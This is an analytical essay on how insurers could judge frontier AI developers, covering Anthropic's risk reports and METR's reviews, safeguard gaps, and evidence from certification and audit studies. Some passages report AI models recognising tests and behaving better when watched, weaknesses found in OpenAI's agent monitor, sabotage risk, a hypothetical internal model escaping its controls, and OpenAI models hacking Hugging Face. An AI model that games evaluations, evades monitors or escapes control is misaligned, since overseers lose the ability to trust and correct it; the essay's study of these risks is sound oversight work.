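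*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's risk report, published on 14 August 2026, with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. It was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

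METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read the private version. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning.

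METR carried out this review as part of a larger investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to the project between 12 August and 29 October and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR's only compensation from Anthropic was free use of its models.

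METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, based on benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

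Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic did not need METR's consent to redact it, but METR was free to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

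Anthropic also dropped one planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. For an insurer, this may have been the most useful part of the project, because it would have measured spending on care directly, and the speed of a company's research is much weaker evidence of how careful it is.

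### What an insurer could have known

An insurer would have read in the August report that the factor was below 2, but not that Anthropic thought it might already be above 2. Public benchmark scores would not have settled the question. Mowshowitz notes that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models, which outsiders did not have, made that explanation much less plausible.

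The difference matters to an insurer because a one-year policy usually covers models the developer has not yet built. At twice the old pace, models improve as much in that year as they used to in two, so claims experience with earlier models becomes a poorer guide to the policy's losses.

Even so, the insurer would probably have had no remedy. Anthropic's central estimate was below 2, and California's ban on misleading statements exempts those a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. If an application form asks only whether the developer has crossed a threshold, the answer is "no" for an estimate of either 1.2 or 1.97. An insurer would do better to ask for the developer's central estimate, its range and the reasons it might be wrong.

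Since 5 November, insurers have had METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence. A British parliamentary committee has tried to get the rest. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. An insurer could make a similar confidential disclosure a condition of cover. But a developer might prefer to go without a policy that would pay only a small part of a very large loss.

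### Other errors and gaps

METR had found worse problems in the same section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how people used the model. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An insurer that checked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed these problems.

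The quality of Anthropic's reports varies by subject. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might undermine the company's own work, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

Anthropic disclosed a more practical failure in its August 2026 risk report. The company uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. For 11 months, an underwriter could have read an accurate description of how the filters worked and still been wrong about where Anthropic used them. A better application question would be what share of all traffic passed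 through the filters last month, and how the company knows.

Outsiders can also test a safeguard instead of reading about it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny, they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this. An insurer could require a developer to pay for a second test after such repairs and delay any premium credit until the results arrive.

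### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect in California, OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by failing to follow its own safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the "high" risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

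OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed this model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of an official finding.

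It was also uncertain whether the model was high-risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company was treating it as high-risk but had no definitive evidence that it reached that level. Whether OpenAI had broken its promise would therefore depend on small differences in wording. The versions below are invented and assume that the safeguards were missing.

| The developer promises the safeguards for any model that... | Could an insurer prove a breach? |
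|---|---|
| it treats as high-risk in cybersecurity | Yes, from the developer's own system card |
| reaches the high level in cybersecurity | Only with test results that settle the level |
| reaches the high level and can work independently for long periods | Only if the parties also agree on how to measure independence |
| it believes needs them | Almost never |

The first version is the easiest to enforce because it depends on a decision the developer has published. However, it could discourage caution. A developer that must provide expensive safeguards whenever it treats a model as high-risk might wait for definitive evidence before treating a model that way.

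An insurer that attached the ambiguous framework to its policy could be in a weak position, because American courts usually read unclear policy wording against the insurer. That could apply even though the developer wrote the framework, since the insurer made it part of the contract without settling what it meant. The insurer could avoid this by asking the developer, before the policy starts, to list which of its current models need each safeguard, and attaching the signed list to the policy.

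In July 2026, OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which is the kind of harm these safeguards are meant to prevent. The hack does not show that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reports. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors.

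### Whether staff can speak freely to evaluators

Outside evaluators learn a great deal from talking to staff, who know which results surprised them and which tests they skipped. An evaluator who sees only documents has to rely on what the developer chose to write down.

The two kinds of review can look similar to outsiders. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked another part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. METR had far more access for the review of AI research, which was heavily redacted. A review without redactions may therefore mean only that the reviewers saw little that the company needed to hide.

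Anthropic engaged Jurkovic and colleagues before it announced wider access for evaluators in mid-October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wants evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Independence may be hard to maintain in a small field. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

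Staff may also withhold information from evaluators their company has invited in. Suppose a developer fires a safety researcher who discussed an unreleased model with an outside evaluator. The developer says the researcher broke its confidentiality rules, and the researcher says the evaluator could not have done its work otherwise.

An underwriter might be unable to tell who is right, and the developer may have good reason to enforce its rules. But enforcing them would make other employees less sure what they could safely tell an evaluator, and some might say less. Nobody reading the evaluator's next report could see what those employees had left out. SB 53 does not clearly help, because it protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to officials or within the company, and an outside evaluator is neither an official nor part of the company.

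An insurer could require the developer to give its safety staff written permission to answer an evaluator's questions, and to name someone who can quickly decide what is too sensitive to share. The evaluator could then report how many interviews it requested, how many took place without a manager present, and how many questions the company blocked. These figures would be easy to put in a contract, though they would not prove that anyone had been candid.

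### How quickly a report goes out of date

A safety document describes particular models at a particular time. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, so its information was a month old when it appeared. The company published four more statements on the same subject over the next three months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What the statement concerns | Acceleration of research |
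|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | Models up to 15 July | Below a factor of 2 |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Progress up to that release | At least 1.5 |
| Early November | Amended share prospectus | The company | May "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model | Threshold not met, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Threshold met |

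The last two can both be true despite looking contradictory, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, because the system card covers only Claude Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus also reflects Anthropic's overall pace and its forecast for later models. An insurer that received only the system card on 9 November would have had the wrong impression of the company, even though the document was accurate. A policy should therefore specify whether a threshold applies to a released model, an internal model or the developer's own forecast.

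Models that a developer uses only internally make this harder. Anthropic's August report covered one such model, Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. If an internal model escaped its controls and damaged another company's systems, the developer's liability insurer might face a claim over a model that had no public launch or transparency report. The insurer could ask for notice whenever a new model becomes available to most employees, a date that METR found useful in its analysis.

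Outside reviews also apply to particular versions or periods. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public version to be similar to the later one, though not necessarily word for word. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. An underwriter can use it to compare the four developers over the same period, but the comparison may no longer hold when a policy comes up for renewal.

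### Models that recognise a test

Developers' reports rely heavily on tests of how models behave, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts published in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The same month, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had declined to give a formal assessment of an early version. Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further work, because the model's output so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

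Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This possibility makes a clean test result weaker evidence of safety, even if the developer reports it honestly.

For example, suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of ordinary tasks. In 1,000 realistic tests, it should fail about ten times, and the chance of no failures at all is less than one in 20,000. Now suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. It should fail only about once, and it has a 37% chance of a perfect score. A model that does harm in only 0.1% of tasks and never recognises a test would be just as likely to get a perfect score, so an insurer could not use that score to tell the two models apart.

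Records of real use are better evidence than more tests of the same kind, because the model would recognise most of those tests as well. An insurer could ask the developer to have an outsider review a random sample of ordinary sessions each month, with customers' private details removed, and compare the rate of harmful actions with the rate in the tests. If the model acted harmfully in 0.1% of tests but 1% of real sessions, the insurer should price the policy on the second figure. The review would still miss harm too rare to appear in the sample, including the catastrophes that safety frameworks are mainly about.

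## Whether certified firms have fewer accidents and claims

ISO/IEC 42001 appeared only in December 2023, so AI companies have had little time to build a record of losses under it. Certificates for workplace safety, quality and environmental management have existed for much longer, and researchers have compared the accidents and pollution of firms that hold them with those of uncertified firms. A British cybersecurity certificate comes with free insurance, so researchers can compare claims too.

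Certified firms could have fewer accidents because safer firms are more likely to seek a certificate (a selection effect). The work of getting certified could also make a firm safer (a treatment effect).

### Injuries at American workplaces

Among standards with a long record, OHSAS 18001 is the closest match to ISO/IEC 42001. It covers the management of workplace health and safety and was the basis for ISO 45001. Like the AI standard, it requires an organisation to follow certain procedures but not to achieve any particular result, so a factory with more injuries than its competitors can still pass the audit.

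*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certifiers' confidential records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. Ten certifiers supplied the name, address and date for just over 1,300 certificates, according to LRQA's podcast about an earlier version of the paper, *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*. The Bureau surveys almost 230,000 workplaces a year, and the law requires private employers to reply. According to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, the analysis focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces, presumably because the Bureau had not surveyed the others at useful times. LRQA and BSI both sell certification, but the researchers worked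 at Harvard and Duke universities.

The selection effect was large. In the earlier version, each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds that a workplace would get certified in the next two years, and each one that caused lost working time with 36% lower odds. Safer workplaces were therefore more likely to seek the certificate, although the standard does not require a good safety record.

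To estimate the effect of certification on injuries, Viswanathan and colleagues used propensity-score matching. They estimated from recorded characteristics how likely each workplace was to seek certification, then matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek it. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if injuries fell from 10 a year to 7.2 at certified workplaces and from 10 to 9 at similar uncertified ones, the estimated effect of certification would be a 20% reduction, from 9 to 7.2.

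Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%. The earlier version also found some reduction in the most severe cases, which usually cost an insurer most, but LRQA describes that estimate as rather imprecise.

Matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. A workplace might hire a safety-minded manager who gets it certified and replaces its most dangerous machines in the same year. The effect of the new machines would then look like an effect of certification. The injury figures also come from employers, who may count injuries differently once an auditor visits every year.

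### Accidents in Denmark and Spain

Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, but found no effect of certification on accidents. They compared 805 certified Danish workplaces with 12,297 matched uncertified ones, using accidents in a national insurance register from 2010 to 2018. The certified workplaces' rate of severe accidents was 14% lower than that of the uncertified ones two years before certification and 15% lower three years after. Their rate of all reportable accidents did not fall either.

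These workplaces may always have been safer, or they may have become safer while preparing for the audit. In the second case, part of the 14% gap would be an effect of certification that appeared before the audit. The study could also have missed a small improvement after certification. A further 10% fall in severe accidents would have widened the gap to about 23%, which is within the margin of error.

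The American and Danish results may differ because European law already requires all employers to assess workplace risks in writing, so certification may add less there. If so, an AI certificate might have less effect on developers now than it would have had before laws such as SB 53.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, of which 1,898 said they had the certificate.

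| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant in this simple comparison, and certified firms had the higher rate. However, that difference probably depends on very few deaths. The study averages the accident rates of individual firms, so one death at a firm with ten employees counts as 100 per 1,000. Eleven such deaths among the 1,898 certified firms would account for almost all of their average rate of 0.59.

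Certificates were also more common in dangerous trades. About 45% of construction firms had one, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education, where minor accidents were only about an eighth as frequent. This is compatible with the American finding that safer workplaces seek certificates, because certified firms can still be safer than others in the same trade. Within Spanish construction, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 at uncertified firms. An insurer already knows a customer's trade, so the comparison within a trade is more useful.

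The certified construction firms were larger, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee, so even that comparison is not quite fair. After Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues allowed for broad sector and size, certified firms still had slightly fewer minor accidents, but certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms. The survey covered a single period, so it cannot show whether firms improved after certification.

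Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that many firms in dangerous trades adopt the standard to look responsible but change little about how they work. That would explain the weak results, but the survey did not measure how seriously each firm applied the standard.

### Pollution and quality certificates

Studies of other management standards also give mixed results. In *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) studied the environmental standard ISO 14001 at 7,899 American manufacturing sites. Certified sites were more likely to have a working environmental management system, judging by the internal audits and similar practices they reported to the government, so the certificates were not purely symbolic. Sites were also more likely to get certified if their buyers were far away, which suggests firms use certificates to reassure customers who cannot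 easily inspect them.

A working environmental management system does not necessarily reduce pollution. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 66 Swedish manufacturers with a certified system and 50 without one over 12 years, and allowed for improvements that firms had made before they adopted it. Certified firms did not improve significantly faster in any of six environmental areas. They may have done better on energy use and waste, and uncertified firms may have done better on air emissions. With only 116 firms, a moderate benefit would be hard to detect.

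*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not. According to the working-paper version, adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Because an insurer pays the costs, it might have gained nothing from the lower injury rate.

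### The claims figure for Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme for protecting organisations against common online attacks. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a questionnaire, a board member signs it off, and a certification body reviews the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the organisation's systems.

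In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a November 2024 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Anne W wrote that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The figure came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. To get this insurance, an organisation must be based in the UK, have a turnover under £20 million, certify its entire operation and opt in. The cover is limited to £25,000 and excludes money stolen electronically, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*. Insurers can therefore learn nothing from the figure about large companies and little about large losses.

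Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports an earlier version of the figure, for 2022, when certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. Having the same policy makes the two groups more comparable, but neither Anne W nor Pye Tait Consulting says the figure is adjusted for business size or type, or gives the number of claims behind it.

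It is also unclear how uncertified organisations came to hold this policy. If they bought it, they may have done so because they expected an attack. They would also probably remember having it, whereas an organisation that received the cover free might forget to claim after a small incident. Either effect would make the certificate look more protective than it is.

For every 100 claims by uncertified organisations, a similar number of certified ones would make 20 according to the earlier figure and 8, less than half as many, according to the later one. The scheme's basic controls had not changed since 2014, so the difference may come from small numbers of claims or from a change in the comparison group.

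Selection probably explains part of the gap. Organisations with current or lapsed certificates told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme. It warns that these organisations may have been overconfident, and some of them said certification had revealed weaknesses they had not known about.

### Evidence about individual controls

An insurer may learn more from which controls a firm uses than from whether it has a certificate. The scheme began after the NCSC's predecessor investigated attacks on several large organisations and found, as Anne W describes, that one or more of the five controls would have stopped each attack. The controls therefore address real methods of attack. But the investigators looked only at breached organisations, so they could not tell how often attackers get past the controls.

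A 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, which Pye Tait Consulting cites, found that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, and that none were mitigated without them. Certified firms will not necessarily have 99% fewer incidents, because an attacker may need only one weakness, and a criminal who tricks an employee into making a payment may not need any.

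Better evidence would come from comparing the claims of firms that are similar in size and trade but differ in one control, such as how quickly they install updates. Cyber insurers already ask about many controls in their questionnaires, so they could make this comparison if firms answer accurately.

A certified management system does not guarantee that specific controls are in place. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five controls that Cyber Essentials requires. An insurer that wants a developer to restrict access to its model weights should therefore ask about those restrictions directly, even if the developer is certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

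### Choosing customers and changing their conduct

A certificate can help an insurer choose customers and set their premiums even if it doesn't change how anyone behaves. Suppose uncertified firms cost an insurer $100,000 a year each, and certified firms cost 14% less, the same percentage as the gap in severe accidents in Denmark. The insurer can afford to give each certified firm a discount of up to $14,000 a year, whether the certificate made the firm safer or it was safer already.

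The reason matters if the insurer wants more firms to get certified. The discount might persuade 100 uncertified firms to do so, for example. If certification has no treatment effect, they still cost $100,000 each in claims, and the insurer gives up $1.4 million in premiums without reducing claims. If certification cuts their claims costs by 20%, the insurer saves $2 million, for a net gain of $600,000.

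The insurer may also already know much of what the certificate would reveal. In the American study, workplaces with fewer past injuries were more likely to get certified, but an insurer that covers workplace injuries has those records. Under Holmström's informativeness condition, the certificate is useful only for the information it adds to those records. It could add more for AI developers, because there are so few records of their past losses.

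Selection works only while careless firms find the certificate not worth getting. King and colleagues explain this with the economist Michael Spence's 1973 argument about education. A college diploma can identify productive workers even if college teaches them nothing, as long as it is harder for unproductive workers to get and the extra pay isn't worth the effort to them.

For the same reason, an insurer's discount can't be too large. Suppose an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate costs a careful developer $100,000 in fees and staff time, and a careless one $400,000 because it has more to put right. A discount of $250,000 makes certification worthwhile only for the careful developer, but a discount of $500,000, which is only an eighth of the premium on a policy that costs $4 million a year, makes it worthwhile for both.

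Customers can weaken selection in the same way. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% of users said they first got Cyber Essentials mainly because government contracts required it, which was the most common main reason. If large business customers demand ISO/IEC 42001 from every AI supplier, careless developers will get certified to keep those customers, whatever insurers offer.

### Applying the results to frontier developers

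There are too few frontier developers for insurers to repeat these studies on them. A researcher needs about 600 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between certified and uncertified groups of equal size. If ten developers each have a 4% chance per year of causing a very large loss, such a loss will occur every two and a half years on average, and 600 would take 1,500 years.

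Minor incidents are more common, but they are useful evidence only if the developers that prevent them also prevent severe ones. The workplace studies give little support for this. The American estimate was least precise for the most severe injuries, and certified Spanish firms had fewer minor accidents but more deaths. An AI developer could likewise make its chatbot give far fewer wrong answers about medicines without making the model any harder to steal.

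The risks would also have to stay similar from year to year. Cyber Essentials can rely on much the same controls as in 2014 because attackers keep exploiting the same basic weaknesses. Frontier developers have no comparable list of controls, and a safeguard that works on one model may fail on the next.

The certificate must also cover the work that causes the losses. An OHSAS 18001 auditor examines how a workplace manages dangers to its workers, and researchers can then count injuries there. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover a developer's business services but not how it trains its models. In that case, even if certification greatly improved the services, it might not reduce claims over faults introduced in training.

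In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 listed American manufacturers with the certificate. Safety improved more at firms whose operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a problem in one part quickly affects others. AI development may be similar, which gives some grounds for optimism, although the manufacturers had a much better idea of what could go wrong than AI developers do.

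Insurers could learn more from deployers than from developers, because there are many more deployers. If an insurer covers 2,000 deployers, half of them certified, and each has a 5% yearly chance of a claim, it will see about 600 claims in six years. But many of these deployers will use the same few models. If 100 claims came from a fault in one model, the insurer would learn a lot about that model but very little about whether certified deployers take more care.

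## Who should choose and pay the verifier

A company that wants an ISO certificate chooses and pays its own certifier, and AI developers will hire their own auditors under the Illinois law. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers also tested a different arrangement.

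### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to send a yearly audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. As safeguards, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

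In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a new system on 473 plants in the regions of Gujarat's two largest cities (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

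Near the end of the trial, the colleges made the same unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors at these plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

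False reports of compliance were about 80% less common under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network. However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because they faced the harshest penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, compared with over 70% where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Similarly,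 an insurer that collects honest audits but charges every developer the same premium should not expect developers to take more care.

### Which parts of the new system mattered

The experiment introduced the four changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If someone checked the work but plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business.

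The accuracy bonuses began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of their effect. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the bonuses started, with no similar jump under the old system. But the researchers did not randomly assign the bonuses separately from the other changes, so something else may have changed at the same time.

Most proposals for AI would change only one or two of these things. The experiment does not estimate what would happen if, for example, the developer still chose the auditor but an insurer paid it.

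Gujarat's board approved the reforms in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random and that plants pay a fixed cost, so a plant cannot pick its auditor or bargain over the price. Legislators could apply the same arrangement to AI developers without spending public money on the audits.

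Repeat checks would be harder for AI because two auditors might reasonably disagree about matters such as whether the safety team has enough authority. A second auditor can rerun a test on the same version of a model, much as a second technician can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor probably would. They measured results over only two years, and warn that checkers could eventually collude with auditors.

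### Rating agencies and the case for insurers

Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have the same conflict of interest as credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued bonds chose and paid the agencies, so a company could hire whichever agency gave its bonds the best grade.

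Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that support this account. Griffin and Tang found that one rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

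Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects developers to look for the independent verification organisation (IVO) most likely to pass them. An IVO that failed too many developers would lose clients, so competition would reward leniency. If passing also protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer would have a reason to do only what was needed to pass. Customers would not correct this, because many of the victims could be outsiders, such as a company that suffers a cyberattack by an AI model it has never used.

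An insurer, by contrast, loses money if it misjudges a developer. Suppose again that a careful developer has an expected loss of $2 million a year and a careless one $6 million. An insurer that mistakes the careless developer for the careful one loses an average of $4 million a year, while an IVO that makes the same mistake keeps its fee and may win the next contract. The insurer also remains exposed for the whole policy period, so it has a reason to keep watching the developer and to demand repairs. It could employ the same experts as an IVO or hire an outside firm, but the people doing the checking would answer to a company that pays for their errors.

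Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers can pay claims. Neither task requires officials to judge whether a model is safe.

But lax insurers may not suffer for some time. A careless developer with a 6% yearly chance of a loss has a 73% chance of going five years without one. During those years, an insurer that undercharges may look more successful than its stricter competitors. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers relied on questionnaires, which shows how strong the commercial pressure can be. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is not enough to make insurers good verifiers, and also wants policyholders to bear part of each loss and insurers to hold enough capital.

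Weil concedes that, for the worst catastrophes, insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. This slightly overstates the point, since an insurer could still lose all its capital, but it could not lose more than that. Suppose a model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and its developer has $300 million of cover. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay at most $0.3 million a year. It would not spend more than that on tests, even if they removed the danger.

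Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of risks that premiums do not reflect. Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security against model theft, are largely the same ones that would prevent catastrophes. The workplace studies give some reason to doubt this.

### The defence of licensed verifiers

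In its Fathom-funded report, CSIS replies to Weil that IVOs would need a public licence, whereas nobody supervised the rating agencies. The claim about rating agencies is roughly right for the years before the financial crisis, since Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission direct power over them only in 2006. CSIS adds that the Connecticut and Ohio bills bar an IVO's staff from owning shares in or working for the companies they verify. It also argues that IVOs would support insurers' own checks and not replace them, because an insurer that relied on an IVO would still have its own money at risk.

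The ban on owning shares addresses only part of the conflict of interest. Rating agencies had a reason to be lenient even without owning shares in the issuers, because the issuers paid their fees. CSIS itself warns that audits without licensing could end up with developers choosing their own reviewers. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose their reviewers, but from a list of licensed ones.

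People with money at risk do not always check the claims they rely on. Before 2008, many investors in highly rated bonds relied on the ratings even though they could lose their own money. An insurer that accepted an IVO's report to save the cost of testing could make the same mistake. It would be safer if it commissioned a few tests of its own and compared the results with the report.

Licences could do more if the government checks the IVOs' work. Under the U.S. House bill, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Officials could also order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much like the repeat checks in Gujarat. But the bill does not specify how often they should order one, or require a different IVO to carry it out. It leaves the detailed rules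 on conflicts of interest to regulators and does not provide for random assignment or central payment.

Weil doubts that the government could police IVOs well. It would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgments, but supporters of IVOs favor private verifiers partly because they think the government lacks that expertise. If the government could build a body with that expertise, there would be much less reason to have IVOs.

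The Gujarat experiment suggests that this objection is too strong. The researchers had engineering colleges repeat only a fifth of the readings. Random assignment requires no technical judgment, since a computer can do it. But officials would still have to decide which firms were good enough for the list, and what to do when two competent firms disagreed about the same developer.

### Proposals for auditing frontier developers

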